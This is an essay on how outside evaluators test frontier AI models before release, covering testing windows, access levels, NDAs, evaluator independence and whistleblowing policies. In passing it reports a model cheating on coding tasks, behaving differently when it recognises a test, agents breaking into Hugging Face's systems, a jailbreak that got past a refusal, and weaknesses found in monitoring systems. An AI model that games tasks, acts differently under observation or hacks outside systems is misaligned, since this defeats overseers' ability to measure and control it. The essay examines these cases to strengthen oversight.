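For Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days to assess whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not check whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this.

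Meanwhile, several METR researchers spent months on a deeper investigation at Anthropic. METR published the results about six weeks after the Opus 5.5 system card, and thezvi describes them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The researchers found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

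The two results can just about both be true. The estimate of a doubling ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI accounts for only part of the increase. The longer study also included unreleased models, so time was not its only advantage. But a reader of the September system card would have been much less worried than a reader of the November report, and an outsider who wanted to object in September would have lacked the better evidence.

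Two weeks can be enough when a model is far from posing the danger in question. METR could only roughly estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at between 75 and 350 minutes. But even the upper figure is under six hours of human work, and METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement for the dangers it was studying.

### What a short window removes

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. In that time, testers can run public benchmarks and try familiar attacks, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat tests that failed.

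Apollo Research received a first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. New tests are also becoming more necessary. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

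Testers also need time for elicitation, which means trying hard to bring out what a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task may succeed with better instructions, a tool for running code or several attempts. If testers stop after the first failure, they may report that an ability is missing when they just haven't found it. Fine-tuning can reveal more, but testers have to prepare the training material and run the tests again.

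A tester who finds a fault then has to reproduce it. One alarming answer proves that the model can produce it, but the developer will want to know how often it happens, whether a normal user would encounter it, and whether the safeguards catch it. If the developer changes the model in response, somebody has to test the new version, as the case of Claude Opus 4 showed.

An objection also has to arrive in time for the developer to act on it. METR finished testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024, three days before the release. It sent OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before that launch. The UK institute's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 ended three or four days before the release, with a weekend in between. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 left more time, ending two weeks before OpenAI published the system card. In the time left, the developer would have to reproduce the fault, consider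 the argument and perhaps retrain the model, and the tester would have to respond if the developer's staff couldn't reproduce the fault.

Charnock and colleagues treat time as one part of a tester's access, separate from what testers may do with the model and what the developer tells them about it. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the output. They may also get early snapshots of the model, versions without safety training, and the model's written-out reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, or lets testers fine-tune the model on their own material. With white-box access, they can inspect and alter the model's internal workings.

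The paper combines these into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a large jump in ability. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, which the paper suggests for several situations, including when the release decision depends on the evaluation. An outside tester who objects to a release is asking for the decision to depend on their evaluation. Yet METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which included raw reasoning and the "railfree" version, would count as black-box.

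Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. If testers can read the probability of a dangerous answer directly, they need fewer runs to estimate it. Extra documents help less, because testers with three days won't have time to read them. But a careless or dishonest tester with deeper access could leak the developer's trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage this risk with technical controls, such as giving testers temporary accounts and keeping the model on their own servers.

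Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-level scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

### How many clean runs rule out a rare failure?

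Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A tester who manages 200 runs a day for five days has 1,000 runs. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent, which would allow up to 3,000 failures in a million comparable uses. In twenty days the tester has 4,000 runs, and if none fails, the bound falls to 0.075 per cent, or 750 failures in a million.

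The bound is the highest failure rate that the clean result leaves reasonably plausible. The actual rate may be far lower or even zero. Whether the bound is low enough depends on the harm. A rate of 3,000 failures per million runs would be acceptable if each failure were a clumsy poem, but disastrous if each were a usable recipe for a nerve agent. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take three million clean runs, or 41 years of testing at 200 runs a day.

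OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 of 400 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A few more days of testing would make an outside tester much more likely to see a fault this rare. A tester who ran 200 such tasks a day would have a 60 per cent chance of missing it after one day, an 8 per cent chance after five days, and almost no chance after twenty.

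Testers can do many more than 200 runs a day if they automate the work and the developer allows it. The assumptions behind the formula are harder to satisfy, particularly in adversarial testing, where testers try to make the model fail.

One assumption is that the runs are independent. A tester might get the 1,000 runs by trying 100 scenarios ten times each. If the model nearly always responds to a given scenario the same way, the nine repeat attempts add very little information. The tester effectively has about 100 independent results, and the upper bound is closer to 3 per cent than 0.3 per cent.

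The runs should also be a fair sample of later use. Red teamers choose prompts because they expect trouble, so the failure rate they measure may be much higher than the rate ordinary users would see. It can also be too low, because testers can get many clean results and still miss a trick that works. A thousand runs of Labenz's plain question to GPT-4 would never have revealed that a cheerful opening got past the refusal. After release, people who want the model to misbehave will look for such tricks and share the ones that work.

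A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. If a model behaves well because it has detected the test, more runs of the same test will lower the calculated bound even though the model is no safer. If the tester has an early snapshot, the bound applies only to that snapshot, and the developer may release a different version.

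A short testing window is much better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a tester gets a dangerous answer on the first day, that finding stands even if every later run is clean. But a developer can't honestly present five days without a dangerous answer as proof of safety, particularly against people who will keep attacking the model for months.

### The case for short windows

OpenAI's argument from automation is partly right. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company had it respond to requests from users' conversations with an earlier model. This produced the figure of 1 in 400 for coding tasks, which came from OpenAI's own employees. The sample is large and fairly realistic, and OpenAI published the result even though the new model misbehaved more than GPT-5.5. A few outsiders typing prompts by hand for a month might not have measured the rate as well.

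But old conversations contain only what people asked an older model to do, so they are a poor guide to what a determined attacker will try, or to new abilities that nobody has thought to use yet. METR's experience with the same model also shows the limits of automatic scoring, because somebody had to decide which attempts counted as cheating. Automated tests free testers to work on harder questions, so they are a weak reason for giving testers less time.

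Staged release is a better argument, because a developer that starts with a small group of users can learn from real use while the possible damage is limited. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model. METR published its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol while the model was still in a restricted preview, which left some time for others to respond before the wider launch. Early customers, however, mostly want to get their own work done. They will notice if a model deletes files, but they are unlikely to find out whether it can help with a biological weapon. A staged release gives outside testers more time only if they keep their access during the first stage and the developer is willing to delay the next.

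Some problems appear only after launch, and developers can monitor for them. Monitoring also matters because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Even a perfect test before release would need repeating. But monitoring has gaps too. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found new vulnerabilities both times. Those systems monitor internal use rather than customers, but they are some of the developers' most important safeguards.

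Finding a fault after launch also doesn't guarantee a repair. GPT-4, for example, kept following a deceptive prompt that Labenz had reported. Some releases can't be reversed. METR has tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek after release, without the company's involvement. Anyone can download those models, so an objection after release can't keep them out of circulation.

Delaying a release has drawbacks. When OpenAI restricted initial access to GPT-5.6 under an arrangement with the US government, it said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems against attack. This is a serious concern for a model with strong cybersecurity skills, though attackers would like the same skills. OpenAI did not estimate the harm from delay, so nobody can weigh it against what another two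 weeks of testing might find. Charnock and colleagues add that developers spend staff time supervising testers, and that a model may change so much during a long evaluation that the results no longer apply.

Testers can have more time without delaying the release if they start earlier. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but did not name a partner or the terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Two months later it had agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Testers could use an early snapshot to build and debug their tests, then run them again on the final version. That would move much of the slow work out of the last week, but testers would still need the final version early enough to run the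 tests and give the developer time to respond.

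## What keeps an outside tester from speaking?

Even a tester who objects in time can usually tell only the developer. Before outsiders see an unreleased model, they normally sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal information the developer treats as confidential. They may also choose to keep quiet because they want access to the next model or another paid contract.

Few of these NDAs are public. The fullest source is a set of clauses that OpenAI published in November 2025 from its agreements with outside testers. OpenAI called them illustrative. They refer to the tester as a "supplier" in some places and a "researcher" or "receiving party" in others, so they probably come from more than one contract, and a particular tester may have signed only some of them.

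### What OpenAI's clauses cover

The contract's very broad definition of confidential information covers anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the tester learns through the work, as well as the contract's terms and the tester's own work product. A biologist who writes a report on a model for OpenAI therefore can't show it to a colleague without permission, even if every idea in it is her own. She can discuss information that has become public through no fault of hers, that she already had, or that she properly received from someone else.

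Testers may use their results for noncommercial research, but OpenAI must approve any publication in writing beforehand. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause as published doesn't limit OpenAI to those grounds or give it a deadline. In October 2026 Reuters reported on a contract that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Reuters had seen the contract but didn't name the developer. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on the firms they work with.

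A model's release only partly lifts these restrictions. Outputs from a "non-public model" are confidential, which includes any version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the tester wants to publish. If a tester studies an early snapshot and OpenAI then launches a later version, the tester's results are still confidential because OpenAI never released the snapshot. Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4 also concerned an early snapshot. Under a clause like OpenAI's, Apollo would have needed permission to reveal that advice even after the launch.

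Under one clause, a tester must keep information secret for two years after receiving it, and must keep a trade secret for as long as it remains one. Two years is a long time in this industry. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra only five months after April 2026, but a tester who learned something about GPT-5.5 that April would have to keep it secret until April 2028.

Testers may also disclose what a law or court order requires, if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception would cover court-ordered testimony, but it would not clearly cover information that a tester volunteers to a regulator. However, some laws limit what an NDA can forbid.

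OpenAI's clauses don't directly address whether testers may reveal that a test took place. The contract's terms are confidential, but that doesn't necessarily make its existence confidential. The broad wording about OpenAI's business could, at least until OpenAI names the tester in a system card.

METR's internal rules are stricter. In February 2026 METR explained that only the researchers directly involved in a test may know which developer it is for, when it takes place and what the model can do. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff shouldn't confirm that they lack access to a model, because people could then work out which models they do have. They may criticise a developer on specific points only if public information fully supports the criticism. A researcher who thought a release reckless because of a private test result therefore couldn't say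 so unless METR put it in an official report.

The clauses OpenAI published set no penalty for a breach. A company can normally sue over a broken NDA or ask a court to stop further disclosure. In the known cases, OpenAI took the quicker step of removing Labenz from the red team and cutting off access for the artists who had shared Sora.

OpenAI's contracts with departing employees once had a much harsher penalty. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, saw the agreement in 2024. It barred former employees for life from criticising the company, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all the equity they had earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped these terms after the press reported them. An outside tester rarely has equity to lose, so the main risks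 are a lawsuit and the loss of future work.

### "We had four days and advised against release"

Terms like OpenAI's could bar a tester from telling a journalist any part of this sentence before a launch, even though it contains no prompts, test results or technical information.

| Words | What they reveal | What could block them | What could free them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We" | Who tested the model | Secrecy about OpenAI's business | OpenAI names the tester |
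| "had four days" | The testing window | Secrecy about the contract's terms or OpenAI's schedule | OpenAI publishes the duration or lets the tester do so |
| "advised against" | What the tester told OpenAI | Secrecy about work product; written approval before disclosure | OpenAI publishes the advice or approves its publication |
| "release" | That OpenAI plans to launch a model | Secrecy about products | OpenAI announces or launches the model |

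The tester has the best chance of being allowed to disclose that it tested the model and how long it had, such as four days. OpenAI often names its outside testers, and METR has published the length of several of its testing windows. Once OpenAI launches the model, mentioning the release reveals nothing new either.

It is much harder for a tester to disclose that it advised against release. If the tester put that advice in a report for OpenAI, it would almost certainly count as work product. The advice would stay confidential even if the system card named the tester and gave the exact dates of the test. Where the two-year limit applies, the tester could eventually reveal the advice, since a recommendation is hard to describe as a trade secret, but by then few people would be using the model.

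A tester could partly get round this by repeating the tests on the released model. One of OpenAI's clauses allows noncommercial publications to include results from a publicly available version. The tester could therefore report that the model gives dangerous answers and say that OpenAI should withdraw it. But the tester still couldn't tell the public that they had given OpenAI the same warning before the launch.

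### What METR could say in 2023 and in 2026

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. All the work was under NDA, and METR had no "right or responsibility to disclose" its findings to anyone outside the developers. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would inform deployment decisions. With GPT-4, METR didn't have the final version and couldn't fine-tune the model. Some people came to think of METR as an auditor, but it corrected them, describing the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight.

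If METR had concluded in 2023 that GPT-4 was too dangerous to release, it could have told OpenAI, but it had no right to tell the public. It also had no duty to tell anyone besides OpenAI.

By 2025 METR was regularly publishing reports on unreleased OpenAI models, but it still worked under an NDA. Its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max needed the same approval from OpenAI as its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

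Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions from its report on GPT-5 included details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report METR had sent OpenAI six days before the launch. Sato said none of these affected METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could still have acted on an objection when it received the interim report, and readers have to take METR's word that the missing context was unimportant.

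METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved the non-public facts that METR could use. METR then wrote a single public report, which did not need the companies' approval. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits in response to their comments.

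The companies still had considerable power over the evidence. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without any public announcement, which METR calls a "silent exit option". A company that disliked its private report could have left, and readers would not have known it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were left out without notice.

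METR itself made some concessions to the companies. It set a high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR lists these omissions among the effects of its need for good relations with the companies. Although cutting weak claims is ordinary good editing, this suggests that METR might have been more willing to keep a flattering claim with equally weak support.

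These terms are clearly better than the 2023 terms, and METR could have published a harsh conclusion based on public or approved evidence. But the report covered AI agents that the companies were using internally, so METR didn't have to advise anyone on a release. The report also said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Negotiating the Hugging Face report

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate on its premises, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. They were investigating an incident rather than testing a model before release, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual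 detail how outsiders negotiate with a developer.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and it agreed with METR on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded three questions that anyone arguing against the release of a related model would need answered: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

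OpenAI agreed from the start that the testers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that wasn't public. The testers' private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in public, so the testers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved. The testers tried to agree with OpenAI on wording that would tell readers what was missing. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

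The authors also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after receiving OpenAI's feedback. Readers can't see this influence the way they can see a marked redaction. Many more people will read a true statement in the first paragraph than the same statement in a footnote.

In a footnote, the authors acknowledged that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this concern affected judgement calls in "the drafting, editing and redaction process". They also mentioned METR's need for good working relationships with companies. They stood by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

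Cooperation also got the researchers better evidence. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They began with about 285 transcripts of the agents' work and ended with about 1,300. OpenAI also gave them much faster use of its models to analyse the material. The researchers had no legal power to demand any of this, so a more confrontational approach might have left them with the original two days and a much weaker report.

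### Dependence on access and pay

Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that developers' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. Evaluators have "very privileged access", she said, but they know they give something up in return. A developer can use this leverage without threatening anyone, by inviting a different evaluator next time and not explaining why.

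Money is a smaller problem for METR. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access and tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for use of their models. For the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could have paid for the credit itself, though it could not have bought access to OpenAI's offices.

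Firms that depend on fees have more to lose by objecting, especially if they also have other business with the developer they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to be its first embedded evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture could risk far more than its evaluation fee if it objected to a release.

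Testers who refuse developers' money need another source of funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluation needs a viable business model. METR has donors, but a virologist whom OpenAI hires for a few weeks probably doesn't. Individual experts and contract workers therefore have the least protection, though a virologist with a secure university job could go without OpenAI's fee more easily than a rater could go without a job.

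Testers also depend on the developer's staff to explain how a model works and what data they are looking at. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to working closely with independent safety organisations. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But if employees believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably volunteer less information, and the evaluator will have a weaker basis for an objection.

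### Are these evaluators independent?

Critics argue that an evaluator can't be independent if the company it examines controls its access, scope and evidence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" and potential conflicts of interest. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." According to Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and that can work with outside experts such as METR.

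METR concedes most of the facts behind this criticism, and its own reports are the source of much of what critics know about the silent exit, the omitted claims and the effort not to deter developers. METR replies that its conclusions are still sound and that each project has set a better precedent for the next. The move from the 2023 terms to those of the Frontier Risk Report supports the claim about precedent. It is harder to check whether the conclusions are sound, because outsiders can't see the material that METR judged unimportant.

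METR has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to developers, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic. OpenAI kept working with METR after the Hugging Face report, and in October 2026 METR announced the weaknesses that it and Redwood had found in OpenAI's monitoring system during a joint exercise.

A critical report doesn't automatically end an evaluator's relationship with a developer, and it is too strong to say that evaluators merely tell developers what they want to hear. But an objection to a release threatens a developer's revenue much more directly than a report on its monitoring system does. Apollo kept its access after advising against deploying Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic had published that advice itself. There is no comparable public example of an evaluator revealing an objection against a developer's wishes, so nobody knows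 what the evaluator would lose by doing so.

The critics' case is strongest on omissions. An evaluator can honestly stand by every sentence in a report and still give the public too favourable an impression because of what it left out or moved to a footnote. Redaction statements help, but they depend on the evaluator's judgement of what was important, which is hardest to trust when the evaluator is worried about being invited back.

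### Would the developers' reasons justify hiding an objection?

Developers have good reasons to keep much of a test secret. It is unclear whether those reasons also apply to the mere fact that a tester advised against release.

The main reason is trade secrets. Testers with deep access may learn how OpenAI trained a model, which could save a rival months of work. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. In the Hugging Face report, the context that OpenAI removed about the model's training might have helped readers understand why the model behaved as it did. But a rival would learn nothing about training from the statement "we advised against release". Before the launch, that statement could reveal that the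 model exists and roughly when it will come out, which is a fair reason for silence until the developer announces the model.

Developers also worry that evaluators will carry information to competitors. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR held non-public information about four rival companies at the same time, and a careless remark about one company's methods could be valuable to another. One safeguard proposed in the 2026 talks about embedded evaluators was to bar them from working inside two developers at once. A competitor would also be interested to learn that an evaluator had objected to a release, but mainly for use in its advertising, which would embarrass the developer without revealing its technology.

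Security is a better reason for hiding who has access. Anyone who can use an unreleased model is a possible target for hackers, and evaluators usually have smaller security teams than the developers. In August 2026 METR disclosed two attacks on its systems. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. This risk could justify keeping a tester's name secret during the test, but it mostly disappears once the tester's access ends.

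Dangerous details need the longest protection. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's ISED, advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or make a test less valid. If a model has explained how to make a nerve agent, nobody should publish the prompt and answer. A bare objection usually contains no such detail, but the tester's name can provide a clue. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 only for biological dangers, so attackers would have learned where to look for a weakness from the statement "SecureBio advised against release". In such a case, it might be safer to wait until the developer has fixed the fault, or to publish the objection without naming the tester.

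OpenAI also reviews reports for factual accuracy. A short objection can mislead people, and Apollo found that some read its advice on Claude Opus 4 as firmer than it had intended. Someone who read only "we advised against release" wouldn't know whether the tester had found a serious danger or just wanted another week. The developer could publish a reply to correct this, and the tester could add a sentence of explanation. Neither remedy requires the developer to be able to stop the tester from speaking.

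Most of these reasons therefore justify delaying an objection or wording it carefully. After the launch, they do not seem to justify permanently hiding that a tester objected to the released version. The case for disclosing an objection to an earlier snapshot is less clear, because the developer may have fixed the fault. But a tester could explain that in the same sentence. Anthropic's publication of Apollo's advice also shows that a developer can disclose such an objection without revealing how it trains its models.

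The risk of deterring developers is harder to answer. If testers could always reveal their objections, a developer might invite fewer of them, or choose those least likely to object. METR and Redwood let this risk influence their report. But if testers could keep their access only by keeping their objections private, the public could not tell a release that every tester supported from one that they all opposed.

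## Whom at the developer can a tester tell, and must anyone answer?

An NDA doesn't stop a tester from raising an objection with the developer, and people with a concern usually start inside the organisation. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites data showing that three-quarters of people who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to settle the matter internally.

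An outside tester would most obviously tell the contact who runs the test. This is quick, and the contact knows the model, but may have no say over the launch date. The tester can also put the objection in the written report, which leaves a record, but the developer's staff decide how much of the report to pass on to the internal safety committee. Testers can rarely contact that committee or the board directly, and Labenz reached a board member only through friends. Some developers run a compliance or whistleblowing line, which lets people bypass their usual contact. Others offer a bug bounty or a web form for reporting individual flaws.

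### OpenAI's compliance line

OpenAI published a revised *Raising Concerns Policy* in January 2026. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had previously sent OpenAI's leaders its findings on the 2024 version.

The policy applies to OpenAI's employees, agents and interns, its extended workforce and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". A virologist whom OpenAI pays to test a model clearly provides a service. The staff of an evaluation firm probably do too, although OpenAI has a separate code of conduct for suppliers and might treat the firm as one. It is less clear whether the policy covers a nonprofit that takes no fee, and less clear still whether it covers a government institute, because the institute tests models on behalf of the public. When OpenAI (2026)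 announced the policy, it mentioned only protecting employees' rights. A tester who wants to rely on the policy would be wise to have OpenAI confirm in writing first that it covers them.

An objection to a release fits OpenAI's definition of an AI safety concern, which is any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include inadequate safeguards and gaps in "launch processes". OpenAI prefers people to raise such concerns in ordinary discussions. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the compliance department or its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. An outside tester who reports anonymously may still be easy to identify. If only three outsiders have tested a snapshot for biological dangers, for example, a report about those dangers probably came from one of them.

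The compliance staff review the concern with experts on the subject. They may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it, or take it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. They aim to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI tells staff that if a decision was well reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". The review could therefore help a tester whose objection never got past the staff who ran the test, but it would do little for one whose objection the leaders had read and rejected, even wrongly.

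OpenAI says the compliance staff will tell the person when the review has ended, but it sets no deadline and doesn't promise reasons. If someone reports misconduct, however, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and gives an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. Intentional breaches of its AI safety policies count as misconduct, so a tester with evidence that staff knowingly skipped a required test could use this procedure. But 30 days may be far too long when preliminary results can arrive six days before a launch, as METR's results on GPT-5 did.

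OpenAI prohibits any adverse action against people for raising a concern in good faith. Its examples, such as dismissal, demotion and isolation, mostly concern employees. Cutting off a tester's access for objecting would presumably count too. But if OpenAI didn't invite the tester back for the next model, the tester would struggle to prove why. OpenAI also treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, although it leaves people free to report to public authorities. A tester who discussed an unreleased model with friends, as Labenz did, could still lose access.

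The policy doesn't require a launch to wait while the compliance staff look into a concern. The board can reverse a release decision, so an objection might lead to a delay if it reached the board. However, the tester can't require the compliance staff to send it there.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The next month it published one for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy is for "individuals working for Anthropic". It is unclear whether that includes a paid outside tester.

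A bigger obstacle is that reports must concern a suspected breach. If Anthropic follows its framework and releases a model that a tester considers dangerous, the tester has no breach to report. Apollo would have had this problem with Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic assessed deception separately from the tests its framework required.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for employees: an emergency alert system, a forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous line for reporting breaches of the framework. Outside the company, users can report safety problems by email, and researchers can raise concerns informally. An outside tester could use either route, but neither is designed for objections to an unreleased model.

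Less is known about the other three companies. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, which appeared before Anthropic's policy did, named Google DeepMind and xAI among the companies that had not published theirs. They may have since. AIWI campaigns for publication because insiders and the public can't otherwise judge whether a company's internal system works. Outside testers also need the policies published because they can't use a channel they don't know about.

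*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that xAI's August 2025 framework committed the company to protecting whistleblowers who report breaches of the framework. It also found that Google DeepMind's framework had become less specific about who makes decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can no longer learn from the framework which committee to write to.

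In the table, "not established" leaves open whether the company has such a rule, in public or in private.

| Developer | Does its policy cover outside testers? | Does it promise a reply? | Does it protect against retaliation? | Can a report delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, if they provide services to OpenAI; unpaid testers and government staff are unclear | Notice that the review has ended, with no deadline or promise of reasons | Yes, for concerns raised in good faith | Not automatically; the board can reverse a decision if the concern gets that far |
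| Anthropic | Covers people "working for Anthropic"; outside testers not established | Not established | Yes, for people it covers who report breaches of its framework | Not established |
| Google DeepMind | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Not established | Not established | Yes, for reports of breaches, under the August 2025 framework; outside testers not established | Not established |

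### Outside evaluation in the safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the practice, and 100 per cent if it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

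The overall scores are low. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and the median was 18. These are the scores most relevant to outside testers:

| What the framework should commit the company to | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting outsiders vet its methods for testing capabilities | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Letting outsiders repeat its capability tests | 50% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
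| Having outsiders verify its safeguards against misuse | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Using external auditors | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Not interfering with outsiders' findings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Letting staff raise concerns safely | 90% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% |

All 12 companies scored zero on interference because none of their frameworks commits the company to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. This criterion matters a great deal to a tester who wants to object, but under the study's weighting, a company that moved from 0 to 100 per cent on it would raise its overall score by less than 0.2 percentage points.

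Anthropic scored 75 per cent for external auditors because it committed to having outsiders check roughly once a year whether it has followed its own procedures. Anthropic excluded "substantive outcomes" from these checks, so the auditor would not assess whether a release was wise. Its 90 per cent for raising concerns reflects protections for staff. Anthropic also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage current or former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns publicly, but that promise does not list outside testers.

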